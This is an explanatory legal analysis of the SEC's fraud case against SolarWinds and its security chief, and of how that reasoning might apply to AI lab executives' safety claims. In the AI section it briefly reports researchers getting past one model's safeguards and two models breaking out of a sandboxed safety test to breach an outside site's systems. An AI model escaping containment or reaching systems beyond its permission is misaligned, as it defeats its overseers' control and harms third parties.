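# The SolarWinds CISO case and personal liability for AI safety and security claims

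## What did the SEC accuse SolarWinds and Tim Brown of, and how did the case end?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces federal securities law, filed the civil lawsuit *SEC v. SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* in New York on 30 October 2023. The SEC accused SolarWinds, a software company in Austin, Texas, and Tim Brown, the executive who ran its security, of fraud over what the company had told the public about its cybersecurity. In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the SEC continue its fraud case over one page of the company's website. The SEC dropped that case on 20 November 2025, before any court had decided whether the page was false.

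The companies that develop the most advanced AI models (AI labs) also publish claims about how safe and secure their systems are. The case is relevant to them because it was the SEC's first attempt to hold a security executive personally liable for such claims.

### SolarWinds, Brown and the Sunburst attack

SolarWinds sells software that IT departments use to monitor their networks. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), it had more than 300,000 customers, including 499 of the Fortune 500. Its main product, Orion, brought in 45% of revenue in the first nine months of 2020. The company went public again in October 2018 after more than two years as a private company.

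Brown joined SolarWinds in July 2017 as vice president of security and architecture, reporting to the chief information officer. He led the security group and spoke publicly for the company about security. He also signed internal "sub-certifications" vouching for its cybersecurity controls, which senior executives relied on when preparing the company's SEC filings. The SEC sued him as chief information security officer (CISO), a title he received only in January 2021. SolarWinds had no CISO before the hack, so the case concerned what he did as a vice president.

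The hack is known as Sunburst, and the hackers were probably working for the Russian state. According to the SEC, they got in by January 2019 through a remote-access gap that a SolarWinds engineer had flagged in June 2018, and planted malicious code in three versions of Orion. SolarWinds then delivered those versions to more than 18,000 customers. The code gave the hackers a possible way into each customer's systems, but they used it against far fewer. The White House counted nine federal agencies and around 100 businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *SolarWinds’ $26 Million Deal in Russian-Hack Suit Gets Final Nod* (2023). A cybersecurity firm that used Orion found the code and alerted SolarWinds on 12 December 2020. The company told investors two days later, and by the end of the month its shares had fallen about 35%.

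### The charges

The SEC brings its cases in civil court, where it has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. Only the Justice Department can prosecute securities fraud as a federal crime and seek prison time, and it must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. When the SEC (2023) announced the charges, it asked for an order against further violations, repayment of any gains with interest, and fines. It also sought to ban Brown from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

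Before the SEC sued, SolarWinds disclosed in October 2022 and June 2023 that the company, its chief financial officer and Brown had received Wells notices, the letters in which SEC staff warn of likely charges (Jenner & Block, *The SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud*, 2023). The SEC did not sue the chief financial officer. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), the SEC amended its complaint in February 2024 to add more support for the allegation that the company and Brown knew of serious deficiencies before Sunburst.

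The first of the SEC's three groups of accusations concerned what SolarWinds said before the hack. The SEC relied mainly on the Security Statement, a web page the company posted in late 2017 to describe its security practices to customers. SolarWinds said on the page that it followed a widely used federal cybersecurity framework and built its products under a "secure development lifecycle", a set of security checks that included penetration testing (simulated attacks to find weaknesses). It also said that it monitored its servers, enforced complex passwords and gave staff access to sensitive data only where they needed it. The SEC called these claims false and material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh them when deciding whether to invest. It also objected to Brown's blog posts and interviews, and to the company's risk disclosures, the parts of its securities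 filings that warn investors what could go wrong. SolarWinds listed cyberattacks in those disclosures alongside fire and power loss, and the SEC alleged that it repeated the wording unchanged while its problems grew.

The second group of allegations concerned what the company reported after the hack. SolarWinds wrote in its filing of 14 December 2020 that the flaw "could potentially allow an attacker to compromise" a customer's server. The SEC alleged that attackers had already exploited it against three customers: a government agency in May, a cybersecurity firm in October, and then the firm that found the code. According to the SEC, Brown, who helped draft the filing, had by then connected the three incidents but had not told the other drafters. When the October victim asked whether SolarWinds had seen anything similar, one of Brown's indirect reports said no, then messaged a colleague,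 "well I just lied". SolarWinds disclosed the two earlier incidents to investors in January 2021.

The last group of claims concerned internal controls. Public companies must keep "internal accounting controls" that reasonably assure that people access company assets only with management's authorization. The SEC argued that source code and networks are assets, so loose administrator rights and weak passwords broke this accounting rule. It also said that the company's disclosure controls, the procedures for getting important facts to the executives who decide what to tell investors, had failed. SolarWinds's incident plan called for telling the chief executive about any product incident to which other customers were susceptible. The SEC said Brown had not passed on the May and October attacks.

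Ten legal claims came out of this. SolarWinds faced five and Brown seven, two of them jointly:

| Alleged violation | SolarWinds | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in the offer or sale of securities (Securities Act, section 17(a)) | Direct | Direct, and aiding and abetting |
| Fraud in connection with the purchase or sale of securities (Exchange Act, section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5) | Direct | Direct, and aiding and abetting |
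| Misleading reports to the SEC (Exchange Act, section 13(a), and related rules) | Direct | Aiding and abetting |
| Weak internal accounting controls (Exchange Act, section 13(b)(2)(B)) | Direct | Aiding and abetting |
| Weak disclosure controls (Exchange Act, Rule 13a-15(a)) | Direct | Aiding and abetting |

Of the two fraud provisions, section 10(b) requires the SEC to prove scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness close to it, while parts of section 17(a) require only negligence. The last three rows list duties that apply only to the company, so the SEC alleged that Brown knowingly gave it substantial help in violating them, chiefly by signing sub-certifications that he should not have signed.

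According to Jenner & Block, the SEC had never before sued a company for scienter-based fraud over cybersecurity failures, used the internal accounting rule in this way, or sued a CISO, or any individual, for a part in such failures. Its earlier cybersecurity cases had alleged at most negligence, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Reach Settlement in Cybersecurity Case* (2025). Under the SEC's theory, the statements would have broken the law even if Sunburst had never happened, and the agency said it was not punishing a company for being hacked.

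### The case against Brown

The complaint centered on the timing of internal security warnings. In August 2017, about a month after Brown arrived, SolarWinds's IT leaders saw a presentation warning that poor security had left the company's most important assets "in a very vulnerable state". The SEC inferred from the presentation's content and from Brown's photograph at the start that he gave it. The slides also warned that business customers were sending security questionnaires and that "[w]ithout appropriate answers we will lose business". Brown circulated the same warning in September and December 2017, and wrote it again in October 2018, the month the company went public.

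SolarWinds posted the Security Statement in late 2017, while this was going on. Company documents listed Brown as its "owner" or "approver", and a colleague who read a draft described it as "aspirational". On 14 December 2017 Brown emailed the chief information officer a review of the year's goals. A green box showed that a public security statement was now in place. One red box showed that nobody was doing penetration testing of the company's external properties or internal security, and another that application testing was limited to one line of business. The SEC argued that this proved Brown knew from the start that the page was false. The evidence is slightly weaker than that, because the page promised penetration testing as part of product development, and only the note about applications directly concerns products. Still, that note makes it hard to call the page accurate.

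In January 2018 an email to managers also passed on feedback that "we don't do some of the things that are indicated in" the section on secure development, and said teams would start adopting the practices that year. The page stayed up, almost unchanged, through the end of 2020. In 2019, when a large customer asked about security testing before signing a deal, Brown told colleagues he had described partially mitigated problems as "mitigated", which "should give [the customer] enough to move forward with the purchase".

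The SEC also cited small stock sales by Brown, who exercised options and sold 9,000 shares in seven transactions between February and August 2020, for gross proceeds of $172,120.85. The SEC said the alleged misconduct had inflated the share price "at least in part", but did not say by how much. It did not charge him with insider trading. Instead, it used the sales to argue that he had obtained "money or property" through a false statement, which one part of section 17(a) prohibits. Jenner & Block also read the sales as the SEC's evidence of motive. If so, the evidence was weak, because the last sale came more than three months before anyone outside the company heard of Sunburst.

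### From the July 2024 ruling to a settlement in principle

SolarWinds and Brown filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a judge to end claims early. In deciding the motion, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the claims over the post-hack reports, the internal controls and every pre-hack statement except the Security Statement. He let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed against both the company and Brown.

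The case then moved to discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The SEC now had to start supporting with evidence the allegations that the judge had so far assumed to be true. On 25 April 2025 the defendants moved for summary judgment, a ruling that a judge can give without trial once the evidence is in and no material fact is in real dispute. They argued that discovery had shown SolarWinds doing just what the Security Statement described, and they relied heavily on the two sides' joint statement of undisputed facts. MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025) quotes the motion as saying that in this document the SEC "now admits that SolarWinds routinely implemented each of the challenged policies". Perera's *SolarWinds Seeks Final Win Over SEC's 'Face-Saving' Case* (2025) quotes the defendants'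 claim that the suit had "devolved into a face-saving exercise".

The SEC replied in June and asked for a trial. It maintained that SolarWinds had hidden "pervasively poor cybersecurity practices" from investors (Corso, 2025, *SEC Calls For Trial In SolarWinds Data Breach Suit*). It cited messages that the company's own employees had written at the time. The defense had explained some of those messages as exaggeration. The SEC argued that when a defendant disclaims "his own incriminating words as 'hyperbole,'" a jury should decide whether to believe him (MLex, 2025, *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment*).

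Both of these are advocates' arguments, and "admits" is SolarWinds's word for what the SEC had agreed to. Still, the point could have hurt the SEC's case, because its amended complaint said this was "not a case about isolated failures" but about systemic ones. Routine practice would make systemic failures much harder to prove. It would not by itself make every sentence of the Security Statement true, since a company can routinely enforce a password policy and still miss some systems.

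Engelmayer never ruled on the motion. He had set oral argument for 22 July 2025, but on 2 July the parties told him they had reached a settlement in principle. They asked him to pause the case while they finished the paperwork and the SEC's commissioners decided whether to approve the deal. They proposed to file the settlement papers or a progress report by 12 September. He agreed and congratulated them on "this productive development", according to Insurance Journal's *SEC, SolarWinds Reach Settlement to End Lawsuit Related to 2020 Breach* (2025). The parties did not disclose the terms.

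### The dismissal

No settlement followed. On 20 November 2025 the two sides filed the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), a three-page agreement to end the case, and the court approved it, according to NYU SEED, a New York University database of SEC enforcement actions. (The stipulation has the wrong dates for both the original complaint and the 2024 ruling. The SEC (2025) gave the correct filing date in its announcement the same day.)

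The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot sue SolarWinds or Brown again over the conduct in the amended complaint. Neither paid a fine or accepted a ban. In return, they gave up any right to recover their legal costs from the government and released the SEC and its staff from any claims over the case.

The SEC wrote that it was dropping the case "in light of the foregoing", which included the 2024 ruling, and "in the exercise of its discretion", meaning its freedom to choose which cases to pursue. An agency can use that discretion to drop a case it thinks it would lose, or one it thinks it would win but no longer wants to bring. The SEC did not concede that the Security Statement was accurate, that Brown had acted honestly or that its legal theory was wrong, and the defendants admitted nothing. The SEC added that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position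 on any other case". The parties did not ask Engelmayer to withdraw the 2024 opinion. SolarWinds told Cybersecurity Dive that the outcome was "a welcome vindication" of its position that its team had acted appropriately. That claim is stronger than the record supports, because no judge or jury ever weighed the evidence.

The reason the settlement turned into a dismissal has to be inferred. Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds* (2025) attributes it to a change of leadership. Early in the Trump administration, the SEC had said it would take the remaining claims to trial. Margaret Ryan became its enforcement director on 2 September 2025, ten days before the settlement papers were due, and later signed the dismissal personally, which Freshfields considers highly unusual. Freshfields thinks the abandoned settlement would have had to include a fraud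 charge, because only fraud charges remained. That charge might have been one that did not require scienter and that the defendants would have neither admitted nor denied. McGuireWoods, another law firm, also allows for a change of approach but raises a simpler possibility, that the SEC doubted it could prove its case at trial.

A co-author of the Freshfields article had worked on the case at the SEC, and Freshfields had filed a brief in it for groups representing CISOs. A McGuireWoods author had led the SEC's cyber unit when the agency sued. Both say they relied only on public information, and the public facts fit either explanation. The timing favors Freshfields's explanation, but a new director who found a strong summary judgment motion in the file could have had both reasons.

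### The investors' lawsuit

Shareholders had already settled their own fraud suit by the time the SEC sued. They filed their first complaint in a Texas federal court on 4 January 2021, three weeks after the hack became public, and a New York carpenters' pension fund led the case. According to Sena, the defendants were SolarWinds, its former chief executive Kevin Thompson, Brown, and the private equity firms Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo. The investors' consolidated complaint (2021) also relied on the Security Statement.

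This suit fared better than the SEC's at the motion-to-dismiss stage. In March 2022 Judge Robert Pitman largely denied the defendants' motions, according to *New York City District Council of Carpenters Pension Fund v. SolarWinds Corporation*, an account by the plaintiffs' law firm, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann. The defendants handed over more than 600,000 pages of documents, and after mediation in October 2022 the two sides agreed to settle for $26 million, about 4% of the $620 million in shareholder value that the investors said the revelations had wiped out. Pitman gave final approval on 28 July 2023, three months before the SEC filed its suit.

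SecurityWeek reported that the settlement covered every defendant, including Brown, with no admission of fault, and that the company's insurers had approved it. The settlement was a single sum for all defendants, and the published terms do not assign Brown a share.

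## Why did the court keep the website claim and dismiss the rest?

Judge Engelmayer kept the claim over the Security Statement because SolarWinds had described specific practices on that page, and the SEC had quoted company documents reporting that SolarWinds did not follow them. He dismissed the claims over Brown's blog posts because the posts were too vague to be fraud, and the claims over the securities filings because the filings had adequately warned investors. He also dismissed the accounting claim because the rule the SEC relied on did not cover passwords.

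The judge took the SEC's allegations as true, so he decided only whether they would amount to fraud if the SEC proved them. SolarWinds later disputed the allegations.

### What counts as securities fraud

The SEC usually has to show that the defendant made a false or misleading statement in connection with buying or selling securities, that the statement was material, and that the defendant acted with scienter. A literally true statement can be misleading if it leaves out facts that would change how a reader understands it. Unlike investors who sue for fraud, the SEC does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money because of it.

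A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information, even if it would not decide the purchase. For scienter, recklessness means ignoring a danger so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

### The Security Statement and the internal record

SolarWinds promised in its Security Statement to give access to sensitive data only on a need-to-know basis. The SEC alleged that the company did close to the opposite, and pointed to internal documents. A June 2017 presentation shared with the chief information officer warned of an "unnecessary level of risk" because too many accounts had administrator rights. In August 2019 Brown prepared slides calling access to critical systems and data "inappropriate", and presentations he helped write in March and October 2020 still reported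 "[s]ignificant deficiencies". An internal assessment against the federal government's security requirements for cloud services rated only 2 of 43 access controls as in place.

Engelmayer wrote that, on these allegations, SolarWinds had given out administrator access on a "largely indiscriminate basis", according to *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* by Downes, Friedlander and Prager. (Their law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had filed a brief for two business groups against the accounting-controls claim.) Engelmayer called the deficiency "glaring" and wrote that people inside the company had recognized it for years without fixing it.

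The record on passwords was similar. SolarWinds said on the page that it enforced complex passwords with both letters and numbers. The internal assessment rated none of the 27 controls for identification and authentication (how systems check who is logging in) as in place. The SEC alleged that one SolarWinds product came with the default password "password". It also alleged that a security researcher had warned the company that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was publicly available.

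The assessment scores are weaker evidence than they look. An assessor may mark a control as missing because nobody has documented it, and the federal requirements go beyond what SolarWinds promised on its page. But Engelmayer could not weigh these arguments on a motion to dismiss, because they concern what the evidence proves. Brown's own slides also described the same access problem.

### Why a page for customers counted

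The defendants argued that SolarWinds could not have defrauded investors with the Security Statement because it had written the statement for customers. Engelmayer rejected this because anyone could read the page, including investors, which made it part of the total mix of information, as Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* explains. The law firm had filed a brief supporting the motion to dismiss. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds* suggests that companies consider showing such descriptions only to certain customers. That would make a securities claim harder to bring, though a misled customer could still complain.

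No SEC rule required SolarWinds to publish the page. The company chose to publish it to reassure customers, and took on the risk of liability if its statements were wrong.

The page's commercial purpose also helped the SEC show that the page was material. SolarWinds sold software to businesses and government agencies that cared a great deal about security, so a serious weakness threatened its sales. Engelmayer thought the alleged failings might be material at any company, but said their importance was "magnified for SolarWinds". This is persuasive because Brown himself had warned colleagues that the company would lose business if it could not answer customers' security questions, and investors care about lost business.

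### Why two topics out of five were enough

The SEC had challenged SolarWinds' statements about five topics: access controls, passwords, network monitoring, secure software development, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cybersecurity framework. According to the law firm Covington, Engelmayer considered the statements one topic at a time when asking whether they were misleading, but together when asking whether they were material. He found that the SEC had adequately alleged misstatements on access controls and passwords. Because these are basic precautions and SolarWinds had presented itself as having sophisticated ones, falling far short on them was enough to make the overall picture misleading "by a wide margin".

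He therefore did not need to decide whether the SEC had a good case on the other three topics. According to Jenner & Block, he had remarked at a hearing in May 2024 that the NIST allegation was "not [the SEC's] strongest one". One likely weakness is that the framework is a tool for evaluating security, so a company can use it faithfully and still rate its own security as very poor.

Downes and colleagues write that the claims about all five topics survived, while Covington and Jenner & Block stress that the judge ruled on only two. These accounts are compatible, because the judge let the claim over the website page proceed without removing any topic. But the opinion doesn't support the idea that the SEC had plausibly alleged fraud on either software development or monitoring alone. That gap matters because Sunburst was an attack on how SolarWinds built its software.

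### How the claim reached Brown

The SEC alleged that Brown acted with scienter because he approved the Security Statement and let it stay online while knowing of facts that contradicted it. His presentations showed what he knew about access controls, and the SEC also alleged that he knew the company did not enforce its password policy. Engelmayer said the SEC had "easily" pleaded scienter. He added that someone in Brown's job must also have known about security incidents that undercut the statement's message.

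The judge treated Brown's knowledge as the company's under *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that an employer is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. So the SEC did not need to show that the chief executive or the board knew the page was false.

Under this reasoning, the warnings Brown gave colleagues as part of his job became the best evidence against him. Downes and colleagues note that Engelmayer saw some irony in the SEC accusing Brown of hiding risks from senior management while relying on documents in which he had repeatedly raised them. Many security executives feared that the case would discourage people from writing such warnings down. The fear is reasonable, but the ruling does not make the warnings unlawful, because the alleged fraud was leaving the page up unchanged after writing them.

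The judge also sustained a separate claim that Brown and SolarWinds had taken part in a fraudulent scheme. Scheme liability covers deceptive conduct and comes from different parts of the same fraud provisions. The SEC alleged that Brown had sent the Security Statement to customers and promoted it in blog posts, podcasts and press releases. As shown below, his statements in the blog posts were too vague to be fraudulent in themselves, but using the posts to direct people to a page he knew was false could still be part of a scheme.

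### Who "makes" a statement?

The scheme claim matters because one part of Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, applies only to a person who "makes" a false statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders*, decided 5–4 in June 2011, the Supreme Court read "makes" narrowly. Investors had sued an investment adviser over false statements in its client funds' prospectuses, the documents that describe a fund to buyers. The Court held that the adviser was not liable for helping to prepare the prospectuses, according to SCOTUSblog's *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders*.

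Under *Janus*, the maker of a statement is the person or entity with "ultimate authority" over what it says and whether and how to communicate it. Cooley's *Supreme Court Limits 10b-5 Liability to Companies and Company Officials* explains that if a statement goes out under someone's name, that is strong evidence that this person, and nobody else, made it. Bloomberg BNA's *Whether the Supreme Court's Decision in Janus Applies to Government* (2014) describes the distinction as one between a speaker and a speechwriter. *Janus* was a private lawsuit, but courts have since applied its definition to SEC cases under the same part of the rule.

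This could have protected Brown from direct liability for the company's securities filings. His sub-certifications were internal and he did not certify the filings, which made him look more like the speechwriter. Engelmayer did not need to rely on this point, because he found that the risk disclosures were not misleading.

Brown was more closely involved with the Security Statement. In Covington's reading, the court treated him as having made the misrepresentations by allowing the page to go up and stay up. But approving the page may not amount to having ultimate authority over it, since SolarWinds published it in the company's name and Brown reported to the chief information officer.

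The SEC has several ways around *Janus*:

- **Scheme liability.** In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that someone who knowingly sends out another person's false statement, intending to defraud, can be liable for a scheme. Lorenzo was a banker who had emailed investors false claims that his boss supplied.
- **Aiding and abetting.** The SEC can sue a person who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to someone else's violation. Private investors cannot. Engelmayer noted that *Janus* would not have blocked such a claim based on Brown's sub-certifications, according to Jenner & Block. But somebody else must have broken the law, so the claim fails if the filing was not misleading.
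- **Section 17(a).** This provision does not require the defendant to "make" a statement. One part prohibits obtaining money or property by means of a false one, and another prohibits practices that deceive buyers. Both require only negligence, so an executive could be liable for a careless error.

The SEC had adequately alleged scienter, so Engelmayer did not need the lower negligence standard to keep the claim against Brown. Had the case gone to trial, that standard would have given the SEC a way to win even if the jury believed Brown had meant no harm.

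### Why the other public statements were not fraud

Engelmayer dismissed the claims that Brown's blog posts, podcasts and press releases were themselves false. He found that they were puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In a 2020 blog post, Brown wrote that SolarWinds "places a premium on the security of its products" and backs everything with sound processes. It is hard to say what evidence would prove that wrong. A claim to enforce complex passwords is more useful to customers because it can be checked, but it can also expose a company to liability if the company doesn't enforce them.

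The SEC had called the company's risk disclosures boilerplate. Engelmayer thought SolarWinds had disclosed its risks "in stark and dire terms", including the possibility of very damaging consequences, and had warned that it could not anticipate or prevent every intrusion. He did not think the law required more detail. A precise list of weaknesses could help attackers, and describing one risk in detail could mislead investors about the others.

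A harder question was whether SolarWinds should have updated the warning in 2020. Courts have treated a risk disclosure as misleading when a company describes something as a mere possibility after it has happened. By October 2020, two customers had reported attacks involving Orion. Engelmayer held that SolarWinds had no duty to update the warning because it did not know at the time that the incidents were serious or part of a single attack.

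This is the most debatable part of the ruling. According to the SEC, Brown concluded after the first incident that either the attacker was already on the agency's system or someone was trying to use Orion in a larger attack. In October an employee told him that the second customer seemed to have had a similar breach, which the SEC said made the larger attack the more likely explanation. But a suspicion held by a few security staff is not a finding by the company, and Covington notes that SolarWinds was still investigating the source of the incidents and whether they were related. The judge also found no allegation that Brown had deliberately withheld information from the people responsible for the risk disclosures.

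Engelmayer also dismissed the claims over the filings SolarWinds made after the hack. He judged them by what the company knew when it wrote them, two days after a customer had alerted it. The SEC objected to the word "could" in the first filing, but he read the filing as a whole. SolarWinds had reported that up to 18,000 customers might be exposed, apparently to hackers working for a state, and he thought this conveyed how serious the attack was, even though the filing left out the earlier incidents.

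He also pointed to the share price, which fell more than 16% that day and at least another 8% the next, as a sign that "the market got the message". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the SEC alleged that the shares kept falling that month as SolarWinds disclosed more details and the press reported that insiders had been warning the company for years. So the first filing did not give investors everything they cared about, though it may still have contained enough information for a company two days into an investigation.

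The SEC has since adopted rules requiring companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and to amend the report as they learn more. Those rules did not apply to SolarWinds. A company that left a filing like this one uncorrected today would have a weaker defense.

### Why the controls claims failed

The SEC had argued that weak passwords left company assets exposed and so breached the rule on "internal accounting controls". Engelmayer held that the rule covers financial accounting controls, which help a company record transactions accurately and prepare reliable financial statements. He wrote that cybersecurity controls are vital but do not serve that purpose.

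The judge relied mainly on the word "accounting" in the rule. Congress had also taken the rule's wording from accounting literature when it passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a 1977 law aimed partly at companies that hid bribes in their books. And he thought the SEC's reading had no sensible limit, because if the rule covered everything that protects an asset, the SEC could regulate background checks on night guards, padlocks on storage sheds and safety measures at water parks.

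This was the first court opinion on the SEC's broad reading of the rule, according to Downes and colleagues, but the agency had used that reading for years. It had brought accounting-controls cases over United's approval of a new flight route and Charter's share buybacks. A month before the ruling, the printing company R.R. Donnelley had agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle charges that included weak cybersecurity controls, according to Paul, Weiss. No judge tests the SEC's reading when a company settles. Two SEC commissioners had called the rule the agency's "Swiss Army Statute" when they objected to this broad use of it.

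The rule on disclosure controls, by contrast, covers more than financial information and can include cybersecurity. The disclosure controls claim failed on the facts the SEC had alleged. The agency accepted that SolarWinds had a system for escalating serious incidents, and did not claim that it was badly designed or often went wrong. It relied on two incidents that staff had classified as too minor to pass on, and on Brown's failure to escalate the remote-access gap in 2018. Engelmayer wrote that "errors happen without systemic deficiencies". He also thought that only hindsight made the incidents look serious enough to escalate.

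The SEC could therefore bring a similar disclosure-controls case against a company whose system failed repeatedly. The accounting-controls theory would succeed only if a judge read the statute differently. That is possible because a district court's opinion does not bind other courts, and the case ended before an appeals court could review the ruling.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
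| Security Statement | Kept against SolarWinds and Brown | Specific claims that the internal record allegedly contradicted, with Brown's knowledge |
| Blog posts, podcasts and press releases | Dismissed | Puffery |
| Risk disclosures | Dismissed | Clear enough warning, and no duty to update after two incidents not known to be linked |
| Filings after the hack | Dismissed | Conveyed how serious the attack was, given what SolarWinds knew at the time |
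| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The rule covers financial accounting only |
| Disclosure controls | Dismissed | A few errors do not show a defective system |

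## Could the same reasoning reach an executive of an AI lab?

The same reasoning could apply to an executive who approved a specific public claim about the lab's current safety or security practices, knew of internal evidence that it was false, and left it in place while people bought the lab's shares. It would be much harder to apply to a general assurance, a promise about the future or a judgment that a model is safe.

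### Who has applied the case to AI

Few writers seem to have connected the case to AI, and those who came closest were not writing about lab executives. The most direct link is in *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026), an article by the law firm Frantz Ward about the "Fable shutdown". In June 2026 the US government took two Anthropic models offline for eighteen days after Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5. The firm is advising organizations that use AI. It lists SolarWinds among the legal risks they face, and takes from it the lesson that "[s]pecific affirmative representations create specific legal exposure". The firm does not discuss whether a lab's executives could be sued, and none of the other cases it cites is a suit against a lab executive over a safety claim.

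Frantz Ward's article also makes the SEC's theory seem more current than it is by saying that the SEC brought similar charges against Avaya, Check Point, Mimecast and Unisys after dropping the SolarWinds case. The SEC announced those cases in October 2024, a year before the dismissal, and charged only the companies.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC treat AI much as it treats cybersecurity. Companies would report material AI incidents as they happen and describe each year how they manage AI risks. The SEC would keep suing over misleading claims. The paper does not mention SolarWinds or personal liability.

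### Specific claims, assurances and promises

A lab usually describes its safety work in a safety framework and in system cards. The framework sets out how the lab tests for severe risks and what safeguards it applies, and system cards are its published reports on individual models. Some sentences in these documents resemble SolarWinds's claim about passwords because they are factual statements that are either true or false, such as a statement that the lab tested whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it.

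Other statements are closer to Brown's blog posts. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Anthropic defended its safeguards as the "strongest", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. "Strongest" is probably puffery, since there is no agreed way to rank safeguards. But Anthropic also pointed to its testing for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and a court could check a claim about testing. Judge Engelmayer's ruling on puffery makes it unlikely that even "We take security seriously" could become securities fraud, a concern that Security Boulevard's *The SEC and SolarWinds’ CISO* (2023) raised when the SEC sued SolarWinds.

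The analogy is harder to apply to promises, because SolarWinds made claims about its existing practices, while much of a safety framework concerns what a lab will do if its models become more dangerous. Breaking a promise is fraud only if the speaker, when making it, didn't intend to keep it or knew that the company couldn't. A lab that abandons a commitment because its rivals won't match it has changed its policy, which is not in itself fraud. But if it makes that change privately and leaves the commitment on its website, it is misstating its current policy.

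Congress gave public companies some protection for forward-looking statements that come with proper warnings. That protection covers only private lawsuits, so it would not stop the SEC from suing, and it excludes statements made in an initial public offering.

### Would investors care?

Engelmayer thought security mattered especially to SolarWinds because of what the company sold. The same argument fits Anthropic well. Anthropic presents its unusual legal structure as part of its commitment to safety on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety "central to its brand" and says a failure could lead to lawsuits, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. The Fable shutdown was such a failure, because a gap in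 one model's safeguards took two products off the market.

Not every safety claim would be material, though, because many of the harms people fear from AI would fall on people other than the lab's investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. In half of the incidents, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Companies had disclosed the relevant type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Disclosure is only a rough guide to what a court would find material, but investors would probably find it easier to sue over a false claim about a lab's security than over one about its models' effect on elections.

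### What would show that an executive knew?

The best evidence against Brown was his own slides and emails. AI labs should have plenty of similar records, because they test models for dangerous capabilities, audit their security and argue about the results in writing. If a safety chief approves a page saying that a safeguard works and then receives a test report saying it fails, the report would be evidence against the chief, as the slides were against Brown.

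A general warning about AI risk would not be enough for the same reasoning to reach an executive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM. He also said the risk from current models is low. His forecast does not contradict any specific claim about testing or access, and because he made it publicly, investors could take it into account.

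An incident may also show that a claim was false without showing that anyone knew it was. According to Frantz Ward, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a sandboxed safety test and breached part of the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If a lab had advertised its test environment as fully isolated, an escape like this would show that the claim was false. To prove fraud, the SEC would still need something like an earlier memo warning of the gap.

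The safety chief of an AI lab may not know about a flaw that the lab's own AI has found, a problem that did not arise in SolarWinds. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly do its research, including safety research. If the chief did not know about a flaw because an AI agent recorded it where no human looks, the SEC would have to show that the chief recklessly ignored an obvious danger.

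### Who approves the claim?

SolarWinds had a named approver for its Security Statement, but responsibility for a safety framework or system card may be shared among more people. Researchers write up the tests, security staff describe the protections, lawyers edit the text, and senior executives or the board may give final approval. A safety chief who approved one chapter could argue under *Janus* that someone else had ultimate authority over the document, but the SEC would still have ways to bring a case despite that rule.

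Shared approval can also shift the risk of liability to more senior executives. If the safety chief reports that a published claim is false and the chief executive decides to leave it up, the chief executive becomes the more obvious defendant.

### An invented example

Suppose that Larkfield AI, an invented lab, says on its website, "Only staff who need our model weights can access them." Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the lab's safeguards. Larkfield's safety chief approves the page in January, believing the claim is true. In March an internal audit finds that 900 employees can copy the weights but only 50 need to. The safety chief reads the audit and leaves the page up. In June Larkfield sells $5 billion of new shares.

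This is very close to the claim that survived in SolarWinds. The sentence is specific and describes current practice, and the audit contradicts it by a wide margin. Investors would probably care, because the weights are among the lab's most valuable assets. The safety chief did nothing fraudulent in January, but by March, three months before the sale, knew that the page was false. The SEC could sue even if nobody had stolen anything.

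The result depends heavily on the details. If the audit had found 55 people with access, the error would probably be too small to matter. If the safety chief had corrected the page or cut off the extra access in April, the June buyers would have little basis for a complaint. The case is harder if the safety chief asks to correct the page and the chief executive refuses. Despite trying to fix the problem, the safety chief could still be liable for knowingly sending the uncorrected page to investors.

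If the website had said only "We take safety seriously", the audit would be embarrassing, but the statement would be too vague to be fraud.

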